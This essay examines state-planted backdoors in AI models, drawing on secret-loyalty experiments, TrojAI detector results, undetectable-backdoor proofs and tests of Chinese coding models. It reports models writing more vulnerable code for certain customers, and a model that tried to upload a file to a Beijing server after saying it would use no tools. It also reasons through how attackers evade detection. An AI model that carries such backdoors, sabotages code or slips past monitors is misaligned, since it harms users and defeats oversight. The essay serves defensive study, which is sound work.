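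Researchers have demonstrated something narrower. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician and present them as the first test cases of a narrow secret loyalty. The models misfired at most once in 100 times when the conversation concerned a different politician. The loyalty was harder to teach than an ordinary backdoor trigger, which reached almost 100% success after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took much longer and levelled off at about 70%. That figure was almost the same in all three sizes of model, so greater size alone did not make the loyalty more reliable.

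It is still conjecture that a secretly loyal model could pursue its principal's interests for months inside a real organisation, across many kinds of work, without anyone noticing, or that it could pass its loyalty on to later models. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that models that develop their own goals might pass them on when they help to train their successors, and a secretly loyal model would have the same opportunity.

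A loyalty that needs no trigger also can't be switched off. The model might act for its principal when the principal didn't want it to, or keep serving a leader who had lost office. It could also favor the wrong person. In the version that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples, the loyalty spread to other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one.

### Speed, intensity and control

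The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer described similar difficulties in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), an article about cyber operations. The attacker depends on systems that belong to someone else and may change or behave unexpectedly. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker who gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose in the other two. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control covers both the target system and the consequences. He used this trade-off to explain why five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine achieved less than many people expected.

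He was not writing about AI models, but most of his argument applies to them. A backdoor can act within seconds of the trigger, but it takes months or years to prepare, so a state that starts when a crisis begins will probably be too late. The long wait also reduces the attacker's control, since every round of training and every new version could weaken or remove the backdoor.

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a corrupted coding agent, intensity conflicts with control. The agent reaches millions of engineers, so it could do enormous damage, but the operatives have to keep the rate of planted flaws within the normal range for AI-written code or someone will notice. They also need a trigger narrow enough not to fire during the developer's own tests. Such restrictions make discovery less likely but leave more of the rival's software unharmed.

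One design partly escapes the trilemma. The payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* fetched instructions from an address the attacker controlled. The attacker could rewrite them at any time after the model's release, which restores some control over the effects. But the payload needs an internet connection, which a defender can block, and investigators can trace the address.

### One backdoor or ten

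An invented example shows how the five conditions combine. Suppose that the model learns the behaviour with a probability of 0.5. If it does, the behaviour survives later training with a probability of 0.8, and the rival is then using an affected version with a probability of 0.6. The backdoor avoids firing early with a probability of 0.5, and the attacker manages to trigger it in time with a probability of 0.7. No experiment supports these particular numbers. The chance that the backdoor works is

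0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.084,

or about 8%, although no single condition is worse than a coin toss. If all five conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.87 for the backdoor to have an even chance of working.

The attacker's obvious answer is to plant more of them. If ten systems each have an 8.4% chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one backdoor works is

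1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58.

By this estimate, a state with ten backdoors would more likely than not have at least one that worked, but it would not know in advance which one. That uncertainty is tolerable for general disruption but bad for an operation against a specific target.

Independence is doubtful, however, because the ten systems may share a base model, a dataset or a developer. Suppose that learning, survival and presence in the current version succeed or fail together for all ten, while early firing and triggering remain independent. The shared conditions all hold with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The chance that at least one backdoor works therefore falls from 58% to about 24%, and adding more backdoors cannot raise that chance above 24%.

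There is some experimental evidence that backdoors in the same model tend to survive or disappear together. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, further training with an unrelated backdoor erased only about 36% of them, compared with 56% of those planted alone. That is about 20 percentage points below what they would expect if the backdoors were independent. But when they deliberately trained out one backdoor in a group, 52 of 60 others also disappeared. Extra backdoors in the same model may therefore help against a developer who suspects nothing, but may give little protection once the developer has found one. Backdoors in separate models might behave differently.

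Discovery could link even systems that share no weights or data. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, one discovery makes every piece of software from the previous nine months suspect. Return to the ten otherwise independent backdoors, and suppose that a single early misfire leads the rival to find and remove them all. In the invented example, each backdoor has a 12% chance of being present and firing early (0.24 × 0.5), and an 8.4% chance of working as planned. The chance that none fires early and at least one works is

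0.88¹⁰ − 0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Under this assumption, the best number of backdoors is six, which gives the attacker a 21% chance. A seventh would add more risk of exposure than it was worth.

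## Could the rival find it?

A rival can search a model for backdoors rather than wait for one to misfire. Detectors have often been able to tell tampered models from clean ones when the models were small and built for a single task. They have also found some simple backdoors in large language models, but nobody can yet show that such a model contains none. The chance of finding a backdoor depends heavily on what the rival has access to, and a government that has downloaded a foreign model usually has only the weights.

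### The TrojAI rounds

Most of the evidence on small models comes from TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began work in 2020. As Reese and colleagues describe it, NIST, the US standards agency, and its partners trained batches of models and planted trojans in about half of them. Research teams then wrote detectors that inspected a model and estimated the probability that it contained a trojan. Each batch was one round of the competition.

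NIST published part of each batch so that teams could train their detectors on models already labelled as backdoored or clean. It kept the rest secret and ran the detectors itself, on machines cut off from the internet, so no team could examine the test models by hand. Because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the secret models. In many rounds, NIST held back a further set of models to check for this.

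| Kind of model | Number built for TrojAI |
|---|---|
| Single-task text models, such as ones that judge the sentiment of a text | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Security models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds | 1,912 |
| Object detectors, which locate things in a picture | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |
| Total | 19,264 |

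Only 1% of the models in TrojAI were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. TrojAI therefore gives much better evidence about finding backdoors in a drone's camera software than in a coding agent.

The programme also made the task harder over time. In the first round NIST published 1,000 models for teams to learn from, but some later rounds gave them only one clean model and one trojaned one. Those rounds are closer to what a government would face, since it is unlikely to have hundreds of models that the same rival has tampered with.

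### Reading the weights

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in California computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, along with measures of the layer's mathematical structure. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or trojaned.

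A method from the University of California, San Diego, looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights of a classifier's final layer. Suppose a trigger makes an image classifier label any picture as a speed limit sign. The speed-limit class then has to accept a far wider range of inputs than the other classes, so it tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights in that layer. Adding up the weights for each class may be enough to reveal which class the attacker chose.

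Weight analysis is fast and needs no sample inputs. But it gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, and doesn't reveal the trigger or the payload. It also does worse on larger models, where many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them looking strange. The institute's team saw accuracy fall as models grew, although Reese and colleagues warn that larger models also need more training examples and that different designs are hard to compare.

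A backdoor is much easier to find with a clean copy of the original model. Reese and colleagues found that when NIST planted trojans by fine-tuning a known model, detectors could concentrate on what had changed. Khilar's method, which also examines fine-tuned weights, recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. This helps a developer whose model an intruder has altered late in training, or a customer who suspects that their copy of a well-known model has been tampered with, but it is little use against a state that hid the backdoor in the original.

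### Working back to the trigger

In trigger inversion, the detector tries to reconstruct the trigger. With an image classifier, the detector starts with clean pictures and adds a small patch. It calculates which change to the patch would push the model furthest towards a chosen wrong class, makes that change and repeats. If one small patch sends nearly every picture to that class, the model probably has a backdoor.

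Text is harder to search because a word can't change by a tiny amount. A team from Purdue University worked around this by replacing each unknown word with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then gradually shifting the mixture towards the words that affected the model most. On 3,839 text models, this method had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

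The table compares the International Computer Science Institute's weight analysis with the best trigger inversion result in the same round. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in PDF files, 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game, 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | – |
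| Agents in a randomised game, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malicious Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. But it worked acceptably in only slightly more than half of the rounds, and their list of scores mostly covers those rounds. Results also varied between teams using trigger inversion. In an image round from December 2020, Purdue scored 0.92 and Indiana University 0.65.

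The main constraint on scanning is computing time. In one object-detection round, where teams had ten minutes per model, several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. Purdue's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by restricting the search to patches of plausible shapes and focusing on the most promising parts of the picture. That shortcut makes sense for physical stickers but would miss a trigger that alters the whole scene.

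### Where detectors broke down

A detector that worked on one kind of model often failed on another. The general idea might carry over from images to text, but researchers had to do a lot of new work to adapt it each time. Even within a domain, a detector trained on one batch of models could flag a new design's normal features as signs of tampering. A state that built its models in an unfamiliar way might gain some protection without trying to.

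False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look trojaned, and so can a clean network with a natural weakness. Purdue's team found that some patches made untampered object detectors give the wrong answer more than half the time. The triggers it reconstructed from real trojans often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish trojaned detectors from clean ones.

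The attacker can also study the detectors. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker could design a backdoor to escape trigger inversion. Khilar's method has a similar weakness. In all eight models that he trained to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the weights, but his rule for combining the parts no longer picked it out.

Given these results, Reese and colleagues recommend several safeguards rather than reliance on any one detector. They want organisations to have models tested before critical use, either by a certification body or by a dedicated "red team" that tries to break them. They also recommend vetting data sources and the origin of models, filtering inputs and outputs while a model runs, watching for unusual behaviour and funding more research. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, quotes their warning that open-weight models need tighter security in critical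 systems, because those who build on them have "little to no control over the training pipelines".

### Language models: perfect scores and an unsolved problem

TrojAI's detectors got a perfect score on language models, yet Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete" for such models. TrojAI's test was narrow, which explains the discrepancy.

Purdue's winning method, BAIT, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence, the model learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next. BAIT tries every word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible start to the sentence and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty, whatever the prompt. If it does, BAIT has probably found the attacker's sentence.

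Purdue's team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. It scored 0.98 on average, against 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It even worked on three closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned through the company's public service. But every backdoor in these tests produced a fixed piece of text. If a backdoor instead made a coding agent write a different subtle flaw in each program, there would be no single sentence for BAIT to find.

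The perfect TrojAI score also comes from a test set of only 12 models. If half were clean, as in the programme overall, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still wrongly flag up to 39% of clean models, at the 95% confidence level.

Most of the language-model research since then has had the same weakness. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models that relies on three common signs of a backdoor:

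- the model tends to have memorised its poisoned training examples, so it may reveal parts of them, including the trigger;
- the trigger captures the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes the output much less varied;
- partial or garbled versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. It needs access to the weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had backdoors that produced insecure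 code, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them.

These are good results for a tool that is given no information about the backdoor in advance. It is less clear how widely the three signs hold. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports the third sign, reporting that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger rarely activated the backdoor, so some backdoors evidently respond to a narrower range of phrases than Microsoft's.

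Memorisation may also fail when the trigger is a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt had any connection with the backdoor. That text stood out when the experimenters compared the model's internal activity with another model's, but it would not have set off the backdoor. The experimenters tested only the idea behind the first sign, so the result doesn't show how well Microsoft's whole scanner would have done.

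Tests of backdoor scanners are improving. *ToxScreen* (2026) introduces backdoored language models with many kinds of trigger, including subjects and writing styles. It pairs each one with a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. This is a useful control, because a scanner that only detects fine-tuning will flag both models.

### Watching for the moment it fires

Anthropic took a different approach in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), a follow-up to the *Sleeper Agents* study. It used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. Anthropic built the probes from the difference between the model's activations in contrasting pairs of texts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the pairs contained no information about the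 trigger, the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with a ROC-AUC above 99%, a figure that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports.

The result was striking, but a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, so it would not help an inspector decide whether to buy a model. It might still stop a backdoored model from acting. Anthropic had also made the models itself, and the way it planted the backdoors could have made the signal unusually clear, so a single probe might not work on a backdoor planted by someone else.

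*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French computing institute Inria, examined the internal workings of models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German at a known trigger. The researchers found features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. A defender could therefore disable the features that reliably identify the trigger and still leave the payload working.

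### Four teams and a hidden objective

Human investigators can combine several kinds of evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting their known faults. For instance, it might add chocolate to a recipe that didn't call for it, because it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

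Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included questioning the model, examining its internal features and searching the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its result can't show that access to the weights made the difference, and one team is a very small sample. The exercise is closer to a developer investigating its own model than to a government inspecting a foreign one, because the government would have the weights but probably not the data. Even the developer can't count on finding poisoned data by searching for it, because some has passed strong filters.

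The model's objective was also easier to find than a well-made backdoor would be. It affected many ordinary answers, so the teams had many chances to notice something odd, and they knew there was something to find. A backdoor might not affect any answers during the audit. The narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained escaped audits that relied only on questioning the model.

Banerjee and Aarne say model auditing, whether by questioning a model or examining its weights, is significantly underdeveloped. Detection has improved steadily with TrojAI and the later scanners, but mostly for backdoors much simpler than the ones Banerjee and Aarne fear.

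### What "undetectable" means

Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which considers a customer who has an outside firm train a classifier. Their two main results differ in what the customer can see.

In the black-box case, the customer can only feed inputs to the model and see its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the tampered and original versions disagree, except with negligible probability. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to prove that an update is genuine. The tampered model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce.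 The proof depends on the assumption that forging such signatures is computationally infeasible, as does most internet security.

In the white-box case, the customer can inspect every weight. Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *ĥ* a backdoored one, and let *D* be any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|Pr[*D*(*ĥ*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]| ≤ ε,

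where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. A test can therefore catch backdoored models only about as often as it wrongly accuses clean ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this stronger result only for certain simple models, chiefly ones that pass the input through a large set of random functions and then learn to weight the results. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to choose those functions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a mathematical problem closely related to one used in modern cryptography.

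Neither result shows that practical backdoors in language models are undetectable. A signature check added to a model may be invisible from outside but obvious to someone who can inspect the model's design. The white-box proof doesn't cover modern language models, which learn their weights very differently from the models in the proof. Both constructions also require an attacker who controls the training, so they are weak evidence about attacks that use poisoned web pages. Most real implants would probably come from training on poisoned examples, and no one has proved that such backdoors are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones in its tests.

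The theorem implies that an inspector who sees only a model's answers can miss a backdoor, however many questions he asks, so questioning alone cannot certify a model as clean.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model's owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that this is possible for some kinds of task, even when the backdoor is undetectable.

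The simplest example is a model that is supposed to compute a linear function *f*, for which

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. Suppose that *x* might contain a trigger. Instead of giving *x* to the model, the owner picks a random *r*, asks for the answers to *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtracts one from the other. The random shift scrambles the trigger, so the model very probably answers both questions honestly. Repeating this with other values of *r* guards against occasional mistakes. The owner gets the right answer for *x* without ever learning whether the model had a backdoor.

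This depends on the task having a known mathematical structure, which writing a program or summarising an intelligence report does not. For language models, the evidence is experimental, such as Huang and colleagues' harmless second backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites another experiment, in which training against disturbances to a model's internal activity improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also aim to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know, the latter by exploiting internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

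TrojAI came to treat removal as a goal in its own right, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Its main measure, called fidelity, combines how much of the backdoor a method removes with how much of the model's ability it preserves. If *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is the model's score on normal tasks, then

fidelity = (*A* before − *A* after) ÷ *A* before × (*C* after ÷ *C* before).

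A method that halved the attack success rate and reduced the model's ability by a tenth would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For image classifiers, a method that corrected the model's internal activity as it ran scored above 0.9. For language models, the best result Reese and colleagues show is 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Two of the seven entries left the models scoring about 25% or less on a four-choice general knowledge exam, no better than guessing.

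A government could apply such a method to every model it used, as a precaution. This would make even clean models perform worse, and the government could not be sure that a tampered model was safe afterwards.

### How often is an alarm right?

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one model in 1,000 is compromised, and a scanner catches 90% of compromised models but also flags 5% of clean ones. A government that scans 100,000 models can expect it to flag 90 compromised models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

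| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 compromised models | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 clean models | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

The other 98.2% of alarms are false because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. For half its alarms to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one clean model in 1,000. Demonstrating that would require testing it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in its test, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

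The invented scanner, which catches 90% of compromised models with 5% false alarms, is fairly good. If the scores of clean and compromised models both followed bell curves of the same width, its ROC-AUC would be about 0.98, better than many of TrojAI's results. Some experimental scanners are probably worse. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled clean models "suspicious" in a first test on eight models and had earlier reacted to a harmless programming tutorial.

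If a second scanner were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, the chance that a model flagged by both was compromised would rise to about 24%. But a natural weakness that causes a false alarm in one scanner may well cause one in another. Recovering the trigger is better evidence than a second score, because investigators can feed the trigger to the model and see what happens. Even then, they may have found a natural trojan, a weakness that works like a backdoor but that nobody planted.

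An alarm is also much more likely to be correct when there is already reason to suspect a model. If intelligence reports suggested a one in ten chance that a particular model was compromised, an alarm from the same scanner would have a two in three chance of being correct. Scanning is therefore more useful for following up a lead than for checking every model on Hugging Face.

If the scanner raises no alarm, the chance that a model is compromised falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. That figure assumes the scanner catches a state's backdoors as reliably as the ones researchers made to test it, but a state could try its backdoor against any public scanner before deploying it.

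## Has any state done it?

There is no public proof that any state has planted a backdoor in a rival's AI model. Security companies have found Chinese models that write weaker code for some customers than for others, and one that tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. A pro-Russian network has flooded the web with text that AI systems may absorb, and the Chinese government has demanded that the American chipmaker Nvidia explain alleged backdoors in its chips. Each case lacks some part of the proof. But a successful operation would probably stay secret, and scanners can miss a backdoor, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

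### What would count as proof

An investigator would have to establish an effect, an intent and a link to a state.

To establish the effect, the investigator gives the model the same task many times with and without the suspected trigger, and changes nothing else. The difference in results has to be too large to be chance. It should also disappear, or at least shrink, when another unusual phrase replaces the trigger, because any unfamiliar detail might make a model's work worse.

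A trigger that changes how a model responds may have arisen by accident. Mentioning Pliny's name reportedly removed Grok 4's safeguards, but nobody seems to have planned this. Poisoned examples in the training data, a developer's internal records or an insider's testimony would be better evidence of intent. The backdoor's design might also be enough to show intent. If a model changed its answer only when it received a valid digital signature, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, it could hardly have learned to do so by accident.

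Even a deliberate backdoor might be the work of a criminal, an angry employee or a company acting for its own reasons. To attribute it to a state, an investigator would need evidence such as an order, a payment or traces of known intelligence operatives in the developer's systems. The company's nationality isn't enough, and neither is a law that lets a government demand the company's help, because the government may never have used it.

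Anyone with a model's weights can test for an effect, but evidence of intent is mostly in the developer's files, and evidence of a state's role is mostly in that state's own files. This is probably why nearly all public findings about models concern effects.

### Weaker code for some customers

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, reported that DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The model wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% otherwise, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). When CrowdStrike asked for a web app for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins.

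A trigger like this would be of little use against the American military, whose programmers have little reason to mention Tibet. It might help an intelligence service spy on Tibetan exiles, although the model wrote secure code for most requests that mentioned Tibet.

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes more than 2,800 trials. The testers posed as developers for a US defence contractor, a Chinese organisation or a Russian defence contractor, and had the models write, check and modify code. In one test, each model built an internal administration tool, once for an ordinary user and once for a US government agency.

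In Booz Allen's tests, three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt indicated that the user worked for the US government. The company also measured how often each model refused coding tasks on subjects that Beijing treats as off limits, such as Taiwanese independence.

| Model | Change in flaws for the US government | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
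| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | About 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | No increase | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Fewer flaws | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, lower than the American model's. So whatever went wrong with Qwen3-Coder does not affect every Chinese model.

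The 130% rise is large, but it is a rise in the total number of flaws, and a longer program has more places for them. If Qwen3-Coder wrote a more elaborate tool for a government agency than for an ordinary user, the total could rise even if each line was just as secure. Claude received the same requests and wrote more secure code for the government, which is some evidence against this explanation, though one American model is a small control group.

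Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and called the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The company has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the US government. It recommended that the government block Chinese models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure.

### Hirundo's 190 apps

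In some ways, the most careful of these tests came from Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from AI models. Luria, writing for Hirundo in October 2026, says the company downloaded a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights and had it build the same web service thousands of times. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. The instructions differed only in the phrase that named the customer.

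Hirundo had the model build 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. It then attacked every app that ran, using ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. This is a better measure than counting suspicious lines, because a flaw counted only if an attack worked.

Luria reports that the apps for the American contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for the Chinese one. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the rates themselves, which were 70% and 59%. The two accounts agree, since

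0.70 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.19.

The 19% is therefore a relative increase, and the gap is 11 percentage points. Even for the Chinese defence contractor, most of the apps were hackable.

If the apps were independent of each other, a gap of at least 11 points in either direction would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time with 190 apps per customer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the true gap could be tiny or almost twice as large as the measured one. Hirundo also made several comparisons, testing whether each app was hackable and whether it leaked users' secrets to other users. Its headline result for the American contractor uses the first measure, while its headline result for the Hong Kong group uses the second, on which the group's apps were 28% more likely to leak. Making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will show a gap by luck. A common correction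 for three comparisons would require a probability below about 1.7%, and the 2.5% for the gap between the two contractors is too high to meet it.

A comparison between two contractors also can't show whether the model writes worse code for Americans or better code for Chinese customers. Another of Hirundo's results compares the American contractor with neutral customers. When the instructions also asked for secure code, the contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable, though that figure comes from only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for neutral customers.

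Many of the apps Hirundo tested did not work properly. BaxBench's own leaderboard counts only apps that pass a full check of whether they work, but Hirundo tested every app that ran, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of what this model writes. A real customer might have rejected many of those apps before an attacker saw them.

Luria claims this is the first proof that the weakness is in the model's weights. Hirundo ran its own copy of the model, so Alibaba's servers could not have altered the code on its way to the customer. But Booz Allen had also run some of its trials on locally hosted copies. A weakness in the weights may also be accidental. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than Booz Allen made.

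### A side effect of political training?

The main innocent explanation is that these models write worse code as a side effect of being trained to follow Beijing's political line. Chinese law requires AI models, their training data and their outputs to reflect "Core Socialist Values". Developers therefore train their models to avoid or reshape certain subjects, and some of that avoidance might carry over into the code the models write. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested instead emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task harms a model's behaviour elsewhere.

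Hirundo's second experiment supports this explanation, although Luria presents it mainly as a repair. The company altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps between customers disappeared. On ten other programming tasks, the altered model built working apps as often as the original. Hirundo had earlier used the same approach on Qwen3.6, a general model from the same family. By its own measure, this cut the share of answers on sensitive subjects that were censored or followed the party's line from 89.8% to 2.8%.

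If removing the politics also removes the weak code, the two probably have a common cause. However, changing the model's weights might also have weakened a backdoor that had nothing to do with politics, as clean fine-tuning weakened most of the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change the model by a similar amount on an unrelated subject and see whether the gap remained.

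The evidence for the repair is also less firm than it sounds. Even if the gap between the two contractors fell from 11 points to exactly zero, with 190 apps for each contractor from each model, a change at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. Hirundo's case is stronger because all three of its reported gaps closed, but another laboratory should repeat the test with many more apps.

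Booz Allen's results fit the political explanation less well. If political training were the whole cause, we might expect the most heavily censored models to show the largest effect. MiniMax M2.5 refused far more sensitive requests than Qwen3-Coder, but the number of flaws in its code rose by less. DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused but wrote weaker code for the US government. Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the time and did not write weaker code for the government. Refusals are a crude measure of political training, though, and four models are too few to establish a pattern.

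A planted backdoor would also have to be rather weak to produce these numbers. Let *b* be the share of programs that are vulnerable without the trigger and *t* the share with it. If the trigger can only add flaws and never removes them, it makes an otherwise secure program vulnerable with a probability of

*s* = (*t* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

For DeepSeek R1 and Tibet, this gives (0.272 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 10%. For Qwen3-Coder, with the Chinese contractor as the baseline, it gives (0.70 − 0.59) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 27%. The backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted worked every time at release.

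That difference favours an accident but doesn't rule out sabotage. The operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario deliberately kept the flaws they planted within the normal range for AI-written code. A patient saboteur might accept a 10% success rate if the results looked like bad programming, especially if the model writes millions of programs. The kinds of flaws would be better evidence. If the extra flaws were all of one unusual kind, which an attacker who knew about it could quickly find and exploit, an accident would be much harder to believe. An assortment of common mistakes would suggest that the model was simply writing worse code.

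### The upload to Beijing

The next case at first looked much more like spying. On 23 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere was running a security test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of Alibaba's newest open-weight models, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then surveyed the computer that hosted it and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

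The file contained only a short placeholder text. But many organisations download open-weight models to keep their data on their own machines, and Cohere said the request could have got through from a developer's laptop. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also worked by making a model contact an outside address, so it is reasonable to investigate such an attempt.

The behaviour was very rare. Cohere saw it in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. A service that handled 10 million actions a week might therefore see up to 100 attempts, since

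10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100.

A low success rate could be enough for an attacker who wanted to steal data from a large service. But proof would require an effect that depends on a trigger, and a behaviour this rare doesn't meet that standard unless someone finds a signal that makes it common.

To investigate, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command, and the model completed it with web addresses, some of which belonged to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened naturally. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* compares the model in this test to an advanced autocomplete, since it had seen thousands of routine network commands in training. The objection to the follow-up test is fair, but it doesn't explain the original attempt, which Cohere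 says happened without a partly written command.

Outside researchers suggested a simpler cause. Developers teach a model to act as an agent by placing it in thousands of simulated working environments and rewarding it for completing tasks. The Indian Express explains that if many of Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on the company's own cloud servers, the model could have learned to save files there by default. It might then occasionally do so when it shouldn't. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company had also seen its models behave oddly in training, and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

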